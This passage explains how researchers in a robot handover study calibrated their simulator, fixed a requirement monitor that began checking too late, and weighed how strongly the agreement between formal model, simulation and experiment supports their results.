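Webster and colleagues corrected the simulator first. They gave the leg and the robot's joints more realistic physical properties, which reduced the drops. They made the simulated tracking system lose the leg in 3.1% of readings, as the real one sometimes did. They also lowered the simulated person's weakest pull from 5 N to 1 N, a value found by trial and error. After 500 new simulations, the success rate closely matched that of the experiments, although the rates of individual failures matched less well. They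 then updated the formal model with what they had learned, and its result also came close to those of the simulations and experiments.

They also had to correct one of the requirements. The original monitor in the simulator began checking only after all three sensors had given the right reading, so it would not have counted a failure if the robot dropped the leg before then. The new version starts checking when the robot grasps the leg.

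In the train study by Gruteser and colleagues, the real network fed the formal model directly. In the handover study, each method had its own model, so a mistake in one could show up as a disagreement with the others. However, the final agreement is weaker evidence than the early disagreements, because the researchers had adjusted the simulator to the same 100 handovers they then compared it with. Predicting the success rate for new volunteers, or for an object of a different weight, would be a harder test.
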